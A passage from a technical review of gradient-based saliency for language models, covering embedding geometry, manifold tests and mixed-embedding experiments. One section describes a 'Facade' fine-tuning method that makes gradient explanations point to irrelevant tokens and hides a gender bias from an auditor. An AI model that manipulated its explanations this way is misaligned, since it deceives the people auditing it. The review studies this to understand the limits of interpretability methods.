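| Question answering | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Surgeon or physician | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |

The misleading slopes remain after SmoothGrad adds noise, so they extend beyond a tiny region around each embedding. A researcher can't remove them just by averaging gradients over nearby points.

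Integrated gradients was much more resistant, and the bump helps to explain why. Along the path from the zero vector to "good", a bump makes the function rise and then fall by the same amount, or the reverse. Its slopes therefore cancel in the integral, provided the zero vector is outside the bump's radius. More generally, if only one word moves, its integrated score depends only on the outputs at the two ends of the path. When all words move together, those outputs determine the sum of the scores but not each word's share. Wang and colleagues used some of this freedom by also fine-tuning the BERT part to have small gradients. The first word then received the highest integrated score in 47.8 per cent of the reviews, but in only 5.6 per cent of the inference examples.

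The merger also affected searches for influential words. In a version of *HotFlip* that replaces the word with the longest gradient, one replacement changed the original classifier's prediction for 31.7 per cent of reviews. With the first-word Facade, it took two replacements to change the prediction for about the same share (31.4 per cent), because the method usually replaced the first word first. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', on data that deliberately included few female surgeons or male physicians. Gradient times input scored gendered pronouns 15 per cent above the average token before the merger and 56 per cent below it afterwards, so an auditor relying on this score would have missed the bias.

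### Slopes left over from the random start

Wang and colleagues built their gradients on purpose. But gradients may also contain components that have little to do with the task after ordinary training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove this for a simple network,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x),$$

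where training changes the vectors $w_i$ and leaves the numbers $u_i$ fixed. They assume that all training inputs lie in a linear subspace of the input space, such as a plane through the origin in three dimensions.

A training step on the input $x$ changes each $w_i$ by a multiple of $x$. Because every $x$ lies in the subspace, training never changes the component of $w_i$ perpendicular to it. The network's gradient is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the active units (those with $w_i \cdot x > 0$). Its perpendicular component is therefore a sum of random starting values, and training affects it only by changing which units are active.

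This component can be large. With standard random starting values, Melamed and colleagues show that its length is, with high probability, at least

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} \times (\text{share of active units}) \times (\text{share of unused dimensions})}.$$

If both shares are one half, the length is at least 0.35. In inputs with $d$ coordinates of ordinary size, the slope needed to distinguish one input from another is only on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.03 for a thousand coordinates. The result depends on the training method. Smaller starting values lead to smaller perpendicular slopes. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights, also shrinks these slopes, because nothing in the data counteracts the penalty in those directions.

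Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, use this theory to select the informative words in a text. They prove that two such networks trained on the same data from different random starting values have almost uncorrelated perpendicular gradients, with a cosine of order $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of unused dimensions. A word's gradient is therefore suspect if it is unusually long and points in unrelated directions in different networks. Their method trains several extra classifiers and discards words whose gradients exceed a length threshold. It then ranks the remaining words by the average absolute cosine between the original classifier's gradient and those of the others.

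For one negative film review, neutral words had the longest gradients, while the new method chose words from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". The method's results on malicious computer scripts also look convincing. Such examples show that the chosen words seem sensible to people, but they don't show that replacing those words would change the output. The method also requires the networks to share an embedding table. Separately trained tables have unrelated coordinates, so the cosines would be small for every word.

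### Whether a vocabulary leaves unused directions

The theorem requires directions in which the data do not vary, and the embedding table may not have any. The Qwen model has 248,320 tokens, each embedded in 1,024 dimensions. For a linear term $\hat w \cdot x - b$ to be zero at every token, its 1,025 unknown numbers would have to satisfy 248,320 equations. Unless the embeddings are arranged in a very special way, the only solution is to set all the unknowns to zero. In that case, the bank's method would not work on this table.

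The embeddings may still differ very little along some directions. Training would change the corresponding weights slowly, so traces of their random initial values could remain. Unlike the network in the theorem, a transformer also learns its embeddings during training, so they may not end up in the same subspace they started in.

Melamed and Caruana look for unused directions in whole texts instead. They represent each review as 500 words with 64 numbers per word, or 32,000 numbers in total, and find that about 6,000 directions contain practically all the variation among the reviews. Some of the unused directions come from the padding that brings short reviews up to 500 words, so they expect fewer for the text alone.

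The unused directions depend on which reviews are in the dataset, not on which texts are possible. If the embedding table spans all 64 dimensions, the possible 500-word texts together span all 32,000, so replacing one word can easily take a review out of the subspace. The gradient in the unused directions then contributes to the estimated effect of that edit. Training on the reviews did not determine the network's output for the edited text, but we can find it by running the network. In the bump construction, by contrast, the gradient remains undetermined even if we know the output for every possible text.

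For a single position with a full table, the gaps between tokens allow the gradient to change without affecting any output on text, but only through a non-linear term. This term need not be a narrow bump. In the film-review example, the function $3(y-1)(y-2)$, where $y$ is the second coordinate, is zero at "good", "great" and "bad", but its gradient at "good" is (0, −3). Adding it would change the estimate for "bad" from −5 to −8 and leave every output on text the same.

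Counting equations suggests that the same is possible in the Qwen model. A quadratic function of 1,024 variables has 525,825 coefficients. Requiring it to be zero at all 248,320 tokens and to have a chosen gradient at one of them gives 249,344 linear equations. The coefficients outnumber the equations by more than two to one, so a solution exists for any chosen gradient unless the embeddings are arranged in a special way. Adding this function, whose second derivatives are constant, to the model's output would change the gradient at that token by the chosen vector and leave every output on text the same.

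Taylor's formula shows what such a function must do. If a term is quadratic, has gradient $a$ at $e_v$ and is zero at both $e_v$ and $e_w$, then

$$0 = a \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta .$$

For each candidate token, the curvature term must exactly cancel the change in the first-order estimate. In the example, the estimate for "bad" falls by 3 and the curvature term adds 3.

### What smoothness rules out

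Ordinary training does not add bumps or Facades, and one can reply that it produces fairly smooth functions, for which the gradient is informative even though stranger functions would fit the same outputs. To make this precise, suppose two networks give the same outputs on text, and that the curvature of each along the segment from $v$ to $w$, measured per unit of distance squared, is at most $L$ in absolute value. If the tokens are a distance $r$ apart, each network's first-order estimate differs from the true replacement effect by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}Lr^2$. The true effect is the same for both, so their estimates differ by at most $Lr^2$.

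Reversing the estimate for "great" from +1 to −1 over a distance of 1 therefore requires a curvature of at least 2 in one of the networks. If the curvature never exceeded 0.1 in either network, the two estimates could differ by at most 0.1. The bound is tightest for close neighbours and does not constrain directions without tokens, so the reply is stronger for a table with no unused linear directions, where any change to the gradient requires curvature towards some token. With the bank's flat data, the gradient could change by any amount without adding curvature.

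Whether training favours functions with small slopes in directions the data do not cover is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from images. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, begin by showing that a gradient is aligned with the data surface exactly when the network is less sensitive to very small random noise off the surface than along it. The change in output under such noise is the gradient times the noise, so noise pointing off the surface changes the output only through the gradient's off-surface component.

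They then argue that penalising the length of the gradient should produce this alignment. The penalty applies equally in all directions, but a classifier needs some slope along the surface to tell the classes apart, while slope in directions off the surface can be reduced without hurting performance on the data. Training with noisy inputs has a similar effect. They acknowledge that this argument is not a rigorous proof for neural networks.

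Their experiments on CIFAR10 support the argument when regularisation is strong enough. With little or no regularisation, noise off the estimated image surface changed the outputs more than noise of the same size along it. As regularisation increased, sensitivity to noise off the surface fell first, while sensitivity to noise along it stayed roughly constant. Very strong regularisation reduced both, and accuracy dropped steeply. So in these networks, standard training alone did not suppress slopes in directions that the data do not constrain.

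Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, directly measured how closely the gradient aligns with the surface containing the data. They generated images of digits with a program that has 10 adjustable numbers, so the images lie on a known 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixel values. They trained a classifier to more than 99 per cent accuracy and computed the fraction of the gradient's length that lay along the surface. The average was 0.31, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector, so roughly nine tenths of the gradient's squared length came from the component pointing off the surface. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to mislead it, raised the fraction along the surface to 0.68.

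The fraction also changed during training. It started at the random level, rose quickly in the first steps and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the gradient aligns with the data surface. Bordt and colleagues confirm this with a theorem for a simple class of networks. They construct a classification problem and an error-free classifier whose gradient lies along the data surface for nearly half of the inputs and perpendicular to it for nearly half. This is the classifier that separates the two classes by the widest margin, not one manipulated to produce the result.

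These numbers don't carry over to token embeddings, because tokens, unlike images, can't vary almost continuously along a surface. The results are still evidence against assuming that ordinary training makes the off-manifold slopes small. But they don't measure how strongly a language model's function curves between two tokens, which the bound on the estimates requires.

Training a language model does impose one constraint on the gradients at the token embeddings, because it uses them to adjust the embedding table. If the table has no other role in the model and there is no regularisation, training can only settle where the gradients of the loss at a token's embedding sum to zero over all its occurrences in the training texts. A bump in the loss that added the same vector $a$ to the gradient in every text would violate this condition, and further training would move the embedding. But a bump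 that added $a$ in half of the token's occurrences and $-a$ in the other half would leave the sum unchanged, so it would satisfy the condition even though the gradient in each text would be wrong by $a$ or $-a$.

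## Measurements of the embedding table: how far apart tokens lie and whether they form a surface

Both Taylor's formula and the bound on how far two networks' estimates can differ depend on the distance between tokens. The embedding tables of open models are public, so anyone can measure these distances.

### Table sizes and row lengths

In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) examined thirteen embedding tables, from GPT-2 (2019) to recent models with more than a trillion parameters. The table below covers six of them. Its last column gives the first-percentile row length as a share of the median.

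| Model | Rows | Dimensions | Short row / median row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 768 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 896 | 65% |
| Gemma 4 | 262,144 | 5,376 | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 163,840 | 7,168 | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | 151,552 | 5,120 | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 5,120 | 39% |

A wider embedding table leaves more room for quadratic terms that change the gradient at a token without changing the model's output on any text. In Kimi K3, such a term has about 25.7 million coefficients and must satisfy about 171,000 equations. That is about 150 coefficients per equation, compared with about two in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

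All rows in Gemma 4 have the same length by construction, while 3,924 rows in Qwen3.8-27B are shorter than half the median length. Short rows often belong to rare tokens, as in Kimi K3, but in GPT-2 the shortest rows belong to frequent tokens.

### The nearest token is not very near

*LLaCO* (2026) measures the cosines between token embeddings in eight models. For each model, it compares 4,096 random tokens with every other token, leaving out special tokens. In Qwen3-8B the average cosine is 0.017, so the embeddings of two random tokens are almost perpendicular on average. The cosine with the most similar token averages only 0.232. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the two averages are 0.016 and 0.336.

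If two embeddings have length 1 and cosine $c$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$. At the average cosines for Qwen3-8B, a token is 1.40 from a random token and 1.24 from its most similar token, which is 88 per cent as far. For Llama, the most similar token is 82 per cent as far as a random one. About one Llama token in a hundred has a much closer neighbour, with a cosine above 0.68 and at most 57 per cent of the distance to a random token.

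Considering only the most similar token therefore shortens the jump by 12 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 18 per cent in Llama. If the slope and curvature were the same in both directions, the curvature term would shrink by the same percentages relative to the first-order estimate. So for most tokens, restricting the search to close neighbours makes the linear approximation only slightly more accurate.

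Random noise rarely moves an embedding closer to another token than to its own. *LLaCO* also describes an experiment with the table of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B, in which all embeddings were scaled to length 1 before noise was added. Even when the noise was almost 11 times as long as the embedding, the original token was still the nearest in about 90 per cent of cases. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every token's direction, so the noise moves the vector away from all tokens at once.

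These figures ignore differences in length, which can change which token is nearest. Two perpendicular rows of length 1 are 1.41 apart, but a row of length 0.1 that is perpendicular to both is about 1.005 from each. Short rows can therefore be the nearest neighbours of almost every token. Quemy found that in Qwen3.8-27B, the shortest tenth of the rows contains the nearest neighbour of 99.7 per cent of the others. Some of these short rows are padding that the tokenizer never uses, so the nearest row may not correspond to any text.

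Tokens that appeared rarely or never in training also tend to have short rows. Quemy examined 36 tokens in Pythia-6.9B that other researchers had confirmed, by prompting the model, to be under-trained. All 36 had rows in the shortest tenth. But short rows are not always untrained. In two smaller Pythia models, the short rows had moved as far from their random starting values as the other rows had.

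*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) lists nearest neighbours of tokens in GPT2-medium, a larger version of GPT-2. The neighbours of "police" include "Police", "cops" and "Officers", and those of "But" include "BUT", "Yet" and "However". The neighbours of "East" include "east" and "Eastern" but also "West", while those of "2018" include "2019" and those of "Nissan" include "Mazda". Replacing "East" with "West" moves the embedding only a short distance but can make a true sentence false. For word fragments the lists are less coherent. The neighbours of "ussed" include "uss" and "USS", but also "Magikarp". This is the name of a Pokémon and the last part of "SolidGoldMagikarp", a well-known example of an under-trained token.

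### Counting tokens in a growing ball

If the tokens are samples from a smooth surface, we can find its dimension by counting. Draw a ball of radius $r$ around one token and count the tokens inside. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the count; on a sheet it multiplies the count by four. On a surface of dimension $k$, the count is

$$N(r) \approx C r^k, \qquad \log N(r) \approx \log C + k \log r .$$

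On a plot with logarithmic axes, this relation is a straight line with slope $k$. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) bases a statistical test on this relation and reports a slope of about 53 around the token "#" in GPT-2. At that slope, increasing the ball's radius by one per cent would increase the number of tokens inside it by about 69 per cent, because so many tokens lie at nearly the same distance from "#".

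The null hypothesis is that the tokens near the chosen one are samples from a smooth surface that does not bend too sharply. The reach, which measures this bending, is the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a unique closest point on it. The reach is small if the surface bends sharply or two sheets nearly touch. For radii below the reach, the plot should be a single straight line. If its slope changes significantly at the 0.001 level, Robinson and colleagues reject the manifold hypothesis at that token.

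Robinson and colleagues also test a weaker hypothesis, which allows the surface to have some thickness. They call this structure a fibre bundle. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) illustrates it with a three-dimensional slab around a two-dimensional sheet. While a ball of radius $r$ fits inside the slab, the number of points inside it grows as $r^3$. Growth slows towards $r^2$ once the ball is wider than the slab is thick. Robinson and colleagues prove that the slope for a fibre bundle can only decrease as the radius grows, so a significant increase rejects this hypothesis too.

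Rejection means the surface either has a singularity near the token, such as a sharp point or a place where its dimension changes, or bends more sharply than the null hypothesis allows. The test doesn't distinguish between these cases. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, so the result depends on that estimate.

### Which tokens failed the test

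They applied the test to every token in four models. Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have identical vocabularies.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

These tokens make up between 0.10 and 0.14 per cent of each vocabulary. Even if every neighbourhood were smooth, a test at the 0.001 level would reject about one token in a thousand by chance, which is about 50 in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 in Llemma and Mistral. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, but they don't describe the correction. If the p-values in their token lists are uncorrected, the counts are hardly above chance. A strict correction, which divides a threshold of 0.05 by the vocabulary size, would then leave two tokens in GPT-2,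 three in Llemma, one in Mistral and one in Pythia. Every table would still show evidence of an irregularity, but there would be little evidence that the other 188 tokens are irregular.

About two thirds of the rejected GPT-2 tokens, such as "nuance", "reckless" and "Palestinian", can only begin a word. Robinson and colleagues describe Pythia's rejected tokens as nearly all fragments or short meaningless strings, although the list also contains "Hebrew", "psychotic" and "chairman". Llemma and Mistral have both kinds, but their lists differ greatly even though the two models share a vocabulary, which suggests that the irregularities come from training rather than from the words.

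Robinson and colleagues also suggest that a token with several meanings may lie where parts of the surface meet. "Monitor" and "affect" can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" is part of "launder", which applies to clothes and money. But many English words have several meanings, so these examples are weak evidence without a comparison with the tokens that passed.

### Conflicting estimates of dimension

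Robinson and colleagues also argue that the estimated dimension varies too much between tokens for them to form a single surface. At small radii, half of the GPT-2 estimates are between 20 and 531, and the median is 389. On a poster, they label the peaks in this distribution. One peak contains numbers, months and compass directions, another contains single English words, and another contains mostly fragments.

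Quemy attributes much of this variation to the short rows. Many of them lie at almost the same distance from a long row, so the number of rows inside a ball around the long row rises very steeply when the ball reaches them, and the estimated dimension is too high. Quemy ran the released test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. Removing the shortest tenth of the table lowered the median dimension at small radii from 507 to 41 and left no token above 300. The number of rejections only fell from three to two, so the short rows don't explain those. However, chance alone would produce about four rejections among 4,000 tokens at the 0.001 level without a correction.

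Other researchers have used low estimates of intrinsic dimension as evidence for a surface. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) concludes that token embeddings are low-dimensional, and its estimates for the Pythia models rise with model size to 122. Quemy reproduced these values, then removed the short rows and found that the estimates fell to between about 10 and 17 and grew little with model size. But these methods assume that the points come from a surface and return a number for any set of points, so a low estimate does not test that assumption.

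Lee and colleagues also argue for a lower-dimensional surface, but their numbers are much higher. They take a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and count how many perpendicular directions account for 95 per cent of the variation. Their examples from GPT2-medium, which has 1,024 dimensions, range from 508 for "56" to 635 for "oit". A cloud of random points gives 611. The values below that indicate some structure around numbers and common words, but they are far from showing a thin surface. A curved low-dimensional surface could also spread over many perpendicular directions, so this count does not contradict Quemy's.

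### Why the tangent directions are undefined

If a smooth surface passes through a token, its tangent space there contains the directions along the surface, and projecting $g$ onto this space keeps only the on-manifold part of the gradient. At a singularity there may be no single space to project onto. For example, where a thread meets a sheet, the directions along the thread form a line and those along the sheet form a plane, and neither describes the whole neighbourhood. If the rejection is instead due to sharp bending, a tangent space exists, but the surface may curve away from it before reaching the next token.

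The problem also affects tokens that passed the test. Failing to reject the null hypothesis means the counts didn't contradict a smooth surface, but they might be too noisy to reveal an irregularity. Many smooth surfaces can pass through any finite set of points, so the tokens alone don't determine one.

In the film-review example, "good" is at (2, 1), "great" at (3, 1) and "bad" at (−1, 2). For every number $b$, the smooth curve

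$$y = 1 + (x-2)(x-3)\left[\tfrac{1}{12} + b(x+1)\right]$$

passes through all three. Its slope at "good" is $-\tfrac{1}{12} - 3b$, which can take any value. Projecting the gradient (1, −2) onto the tangents of two such curves gives different predictions:

| Slope of the curve at "good" | Projected gradient | Estimate for "great" | Estimate for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | +1 | −3 |
| 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | +1 |
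| No projection | (1, −2) | +1 | −5 |

Choosing the curve that bends least is reliable only if the tokens are close together compared with the scale on which the surface bends. But in Qwen3-8B, a typical token's most similar neighbour is almost as far away as a random token.

A researcher can always fit a flat space to a token's neighbours and project the gradient onto it, but the result depends on how many neighbours and dimensions the researcher uses. In GPT-2, Robinson and colleagues found a median dimension of 389 at small radii and 14 at larger ones. A random gradient would keep about 71 per cent of its length when projected onto a 389-dimensional space and about 14 per cent when projected onto a 14-dimensional one. For Llemma, the median at small radii was 4,096, the full width of the table, so the projection would remove nothing.

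To account for Robinson and colleagues' result, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes separate smooth pieces in small neighbourhoods of related tokens instead of one surface. A projection would then make sense inside a piece, but only after someone decides which tokens belong to it, and there would again be several tangent spaces where pieces meet.

The first-order estimate for a particular replacement doesn't depend on whether the embeddings form a surface. It uses only the gradient's component along the line between the two embeddings, and the table determines that line exactly. Projecting the gradient onto a tangent space can remove part of this component, as it does for "bad" in the example.

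### Whole texts and later layers

The test concerns the embeddings of single tokens, before the model has processed any context. Robinson and colleagues argue that longer texts don't reliably remove the singularities. They claim that if the set of single tokens isn't a manifold, the sets of texts of two successive lengths can't both be manifolds. Their proof assumes that if a space and its product with a second space are both manifolds, the second space must be one too. This is false in general. In the 1950s the topologist R. H. Bing constructed a space that isn't a manifold but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Such spaces are exotic, and the claim may hold for simpler singularities, but the proof doesn't establish it.

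Robinson and colleagues also give conditions under which a typical transformer would carry the singularities into its output. With the dimensions estimated at small radii, Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions, while GPT-2 and Llemma don't. They infer that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable responses, but leave testing this to future work. Their theorem concerns the shape of the set of outputs and gives no estimate of how much the output changes when one word replaces another.

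*Curved Inference* (2025) notes that irregularities in the table "may or may not persist during inference". After the first attention layer, the vector at "good" depends on the words before it, so one token produces many different vectors. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, and their vectors could fill many of the gaps between rows of the table. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the dimension of the token vectors within a prompt at each layer and finds that it peaks in the early to middle layers. It also doesn't test whether the vectors form a surface. If a surface exists at a later layer, one could project the gradient there onto its tangent space, but any replacement token at the input would still have to come from the isolated rows of the table.

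## Experiments with input vectors that match no token

Researchers can run an open model on a vector that matches no token by skipping the lookup in the embedding table and entering the vector directly. Some experiments mix the embeddings of two tokens, which gives points on the segment between them, the same segment used in Taylor's formula. Others use gradient descent to search in every direction for a vector with a particular effect.

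### From "apples" to "bananas"

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, 2025) interpolated linearly between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Mistral.

When the mixture replaced "apples" in "Are apples red?", the models' answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no" as the share of "bananas" grew. When asked whether the mixture was a fruit, the models always answered "yes". They also continued "Alice bought some [mixture] at the" as if the mixture were an ordinary noun. Similarly, the models always treated mixtures of "cats" and "dogs" as animals, but whether they said the animal meowed depended on the proportions.

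The answers to the colour question were less expected. In Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and partly Gemma 2, the most common colour changed from red to green to yellow along the path. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. But real apples and bananas can both be green, so a simpler explanation is that the models mix their answers for the two fruits. Suppose a model gives "red" 55 per cent and "green" 45 per cent for apples, and "yellow" 55 per cent and "green" 45 per cent for bananas. An equal average of these outputs gives "green" 45 per cent and the other two colours 27.5 per cent each. "Green" can therefore be the most likely answer in the middle of the path even if the model has no concept of an intermediate fruit.

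To check that the middle of the path was not a third word, the researchers asked the models to repeat the mixed word. Only tokens related to apples and bananas received noticeable probability. So when the input is a vector between two related words, the models give sensible answers that depend on the question, even though their training included no such vectors.

### Smooth but steep

A smooth change can still be far from linear. Marro and colleagues also tested 50 pairs of objects with four yes-or-no questions each. One question was about a property both objects have, two were about a property only one has, and one was about a property neither has. They moved from one sentence to the other in 40 steps. They had to exclude cases where a model's tokenizer split the two sentences into different numbers of tokens, which left 712 of the 1,200 combinations of model and question.

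For each combination, they found the steepest slope of the answer's probability and divided it by the difference between the highest and lowest probability on the path. For a path of length 1, this ratio is 1 if the probability changes in a straight line. The average ratio was 6.2, and the models ranged from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi-3. At a ratio of 6.2, the whole change in probability would fit into 16 per cent of the path.

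The S-shaped probability curve in the earlier saturation example had a steepest slope of 3. A curve of the same shape with a steepest slope of 6.2 would start with a slope of about 0.0001 instead of 0.030, so the gradient at "apples" would underestimate the effect even more.

We can't tell how often this happens, because Marro and colleagues don't report the slopes at the tokens themselves. Their score also gives a question the same weight whether its answer barely changes or reverses, so a tiny wiggle in a nearly constant curve can produce a high score.

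They also counted how often the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range between its values at the two ends of the path. This happened in 21 per cent of combinations, from 10 per cent in Gemma 2 to 32 per cent in Llama 3. An average of the outputs on the two real sentences could not fall outside this range. A curve that leaves the range must also return to it, so on part of the path its slope has the opposite sign to the true replacement effect, as in the earlier example of a slope without a change.

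### Flat regions and sudden transitions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) mixed vectors later in the model, after its first layer. They took the vectors at the last position of two prompts, changed one into the other in small steps, and measured how far the final layer's output moved.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", which need different continuations. In Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, then hardly changed again. For a pair that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions and suggest that prompts with similar meanings share one.

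As with saturation, a first-order estimate is much too small if the curve starts flat and jumps later, but about the right size if the curve rises at a constant rate. Gradients would therefore work best for replacements such as "mist" to "dust", which change the meaning least. However, the evidence for this contrast is mainly three pairs of each kind in one small model, and the contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

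They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while models with random weights gave nearly straight curves. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. The words before the last position always came from the first passage, so even the end of the path combined a context and a vector that don't normally occur together. These curves therefore don't describe the replacement of one token in a real text.

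The stable regions are also much larger than the pieces on which a piecewise linear network is exactly linear. During a typical crossing from one region to another, hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates changed sign, and most of these changes had little visible effect on the output.

### A thousand mixtures in newer models

*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) returned to mixtures of token embeddings, with 1,000 test items and models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Each item consists of a question with a gap for one word, such as whether something is big or small, and two words to mix, such as "whale" and "atom". Backour kept only items for which the models gave the expected answer a probability of at least one half with each of the two real words, so replacing one word with the other has a large true effect in every item.

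Let $h(w)$ be the model's last internal vector when one word has weight $w$ and the other has weight $1-w$. Backour measures how far this vector has moved between its two end points:

$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\big(h(w) - h(0)\big) \cdot \big(h(1) - h(0)\big)}{\|h(1) - h(0)\|^2}.$$

If the network were linear along the path, $\alpha(w)$ would equal $w$. If it switched suddenly from one word to the other at the halfway point, $\alpha$ would jump from 0 to 1 there, and its average distance from $w$ would be one quarter. Backour converts this average distance to a score that is 1 for the linear case and 0 for the sudden switch. The table compares trained models with copies that have random weights.

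| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The architecture alone makes the path somewhat non-linear, and training makes it much more so. The largest models come closest to a sudden switch. In Qwen3.5-4B the effect builds up gradually, with the score falling from 0.82 after the first layer to 0.51 a quarter of the way through the network and 0.33 at the end.

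The model computes its logits from $h$ by matrix multiplication, so every logit would be linear in $w$ if $h$ moved in a straight line at constant speed. The low scores therefore show that much of the non-linearity arises before the final softmax. Using log-odds instead of probabilities made the estimate exact in the saturation example, but it would not remove this non-linearity.

This result is compatible with the smooth transitions from "apples" to "bananas", because an output can change smoothly over a short part of the path and still look almost like a switch over the whole path. An S-shaped curve with a steepest slope of 6.2 would score about 0.22 on Backour's scale, close to the scores of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B. The comparison is rough, because one experiment measured probabilities and the other measured internal vectors.

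Mixtures of three words gave similar results. Backour made vectors by giving a weight of one half to a word for something red, such as "blood", and one quarter each to words for something green and something blue, such as "grass" and "sky". When asked for the colour, the model gave "red" an average probability of 99.5 per cent, whereas averaging its outputs for the three words would give about 50 per cent.

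These experiments make it likely that gradients greatly underestimate the effects of many important replacements. They don't show that gradients rank the replacements incorrectly. If the slopes at a token were all a thousand times too small, the ranking would still be correct.

### Feeding mixtures back to reasoning models

Some researchers use mixed embeddings to try to improve a model's reasoning. A reasoning model normally writes out its intermediate steps one token at a time. *Soft Thinking* (2025) instead proposes feeding the model, at each step, the average of the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities it has just computed. This is meant to let the model follow several lines of reasoning at once. The paper reports higher accuracy and shorter reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, without further training.

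Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested the same method on three models with 32 billion parameters and eight sets of problems, and found no such improvement. On average, the three models solved 72.1, 80.1 and 79.2 per cent of the problems with mixed embeddings, and 78.5, 82.4 and 83.0 per cent with ordinary random sampling of tokens. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) calls the method's benefits for models trained on ordinary tokens "contested", and proposes training models with noisy mixtures instead.

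To find out why, Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning of one of the models, QwQ-32B, by running it on the mixture, on the most likely token alone and on the second most likely token alone. The output for the mixture was nearly identical to the output for the most likely token, and often almost as different as possible from the output for the second. They conclude that the model follows only the most likely token.

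However, a linear function could also behave in this way if the most likely token had nearly all the weight. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, measured the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one token has all the weight. The average was 0.18 nats in QwQ-32B and 0.10 in the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B. For comparison, two tokens with weights of 96 and 4 per cent have an entropy of about 0.17 nats. Most of these mixtures are therefore very close to a real token, and we would expect the output to be close too. They found average cosines of 0.996 and 0.998 between the internal vectors for the mixture and for the most likely token. These high values provide little evidence about the middle of the path.

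In a more informative test, Wu and colleagues set the weights to 60 and 40 per cent. They converted the internal vectors at each layer into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In the first two or three layers, the predictions overlapped increasingly with those for both tokens. In later layers, the overlap with the 60 per cent token rose to nearly 100 per cent, while the overlap with the other token fell. This agrees with the gradual build-up that Backour measured in Qwen3.5-4B.

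Even a network that was perfectly linear up to its logits would not preserve a mixture for long. Suppose that the mixture contains two tokens, $A$ with weight $w$ and $B$ with weight $1-w$, and write $u = 2w - 1$, so that $u$ is zero for an equal mixture. In Backour's simplest case, with no overall preference for either token, the softmax turns $u$ into

$$u' = \tanh\left(\frac{L u}{2}\right)$$

at the next step. The number $L$ measures how differently the two tokens affect the next prediction. If $L$ is 4, a weight of 0.60 becomes 0.69, then 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97. If $L$ is 1, it becomes 0.55, then 0.52 and 0.51, so any initial preference disappears. The change from one behaviour to the other comes at $L = 2$. In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, the measured values were mostly above 2, so small differences grew.

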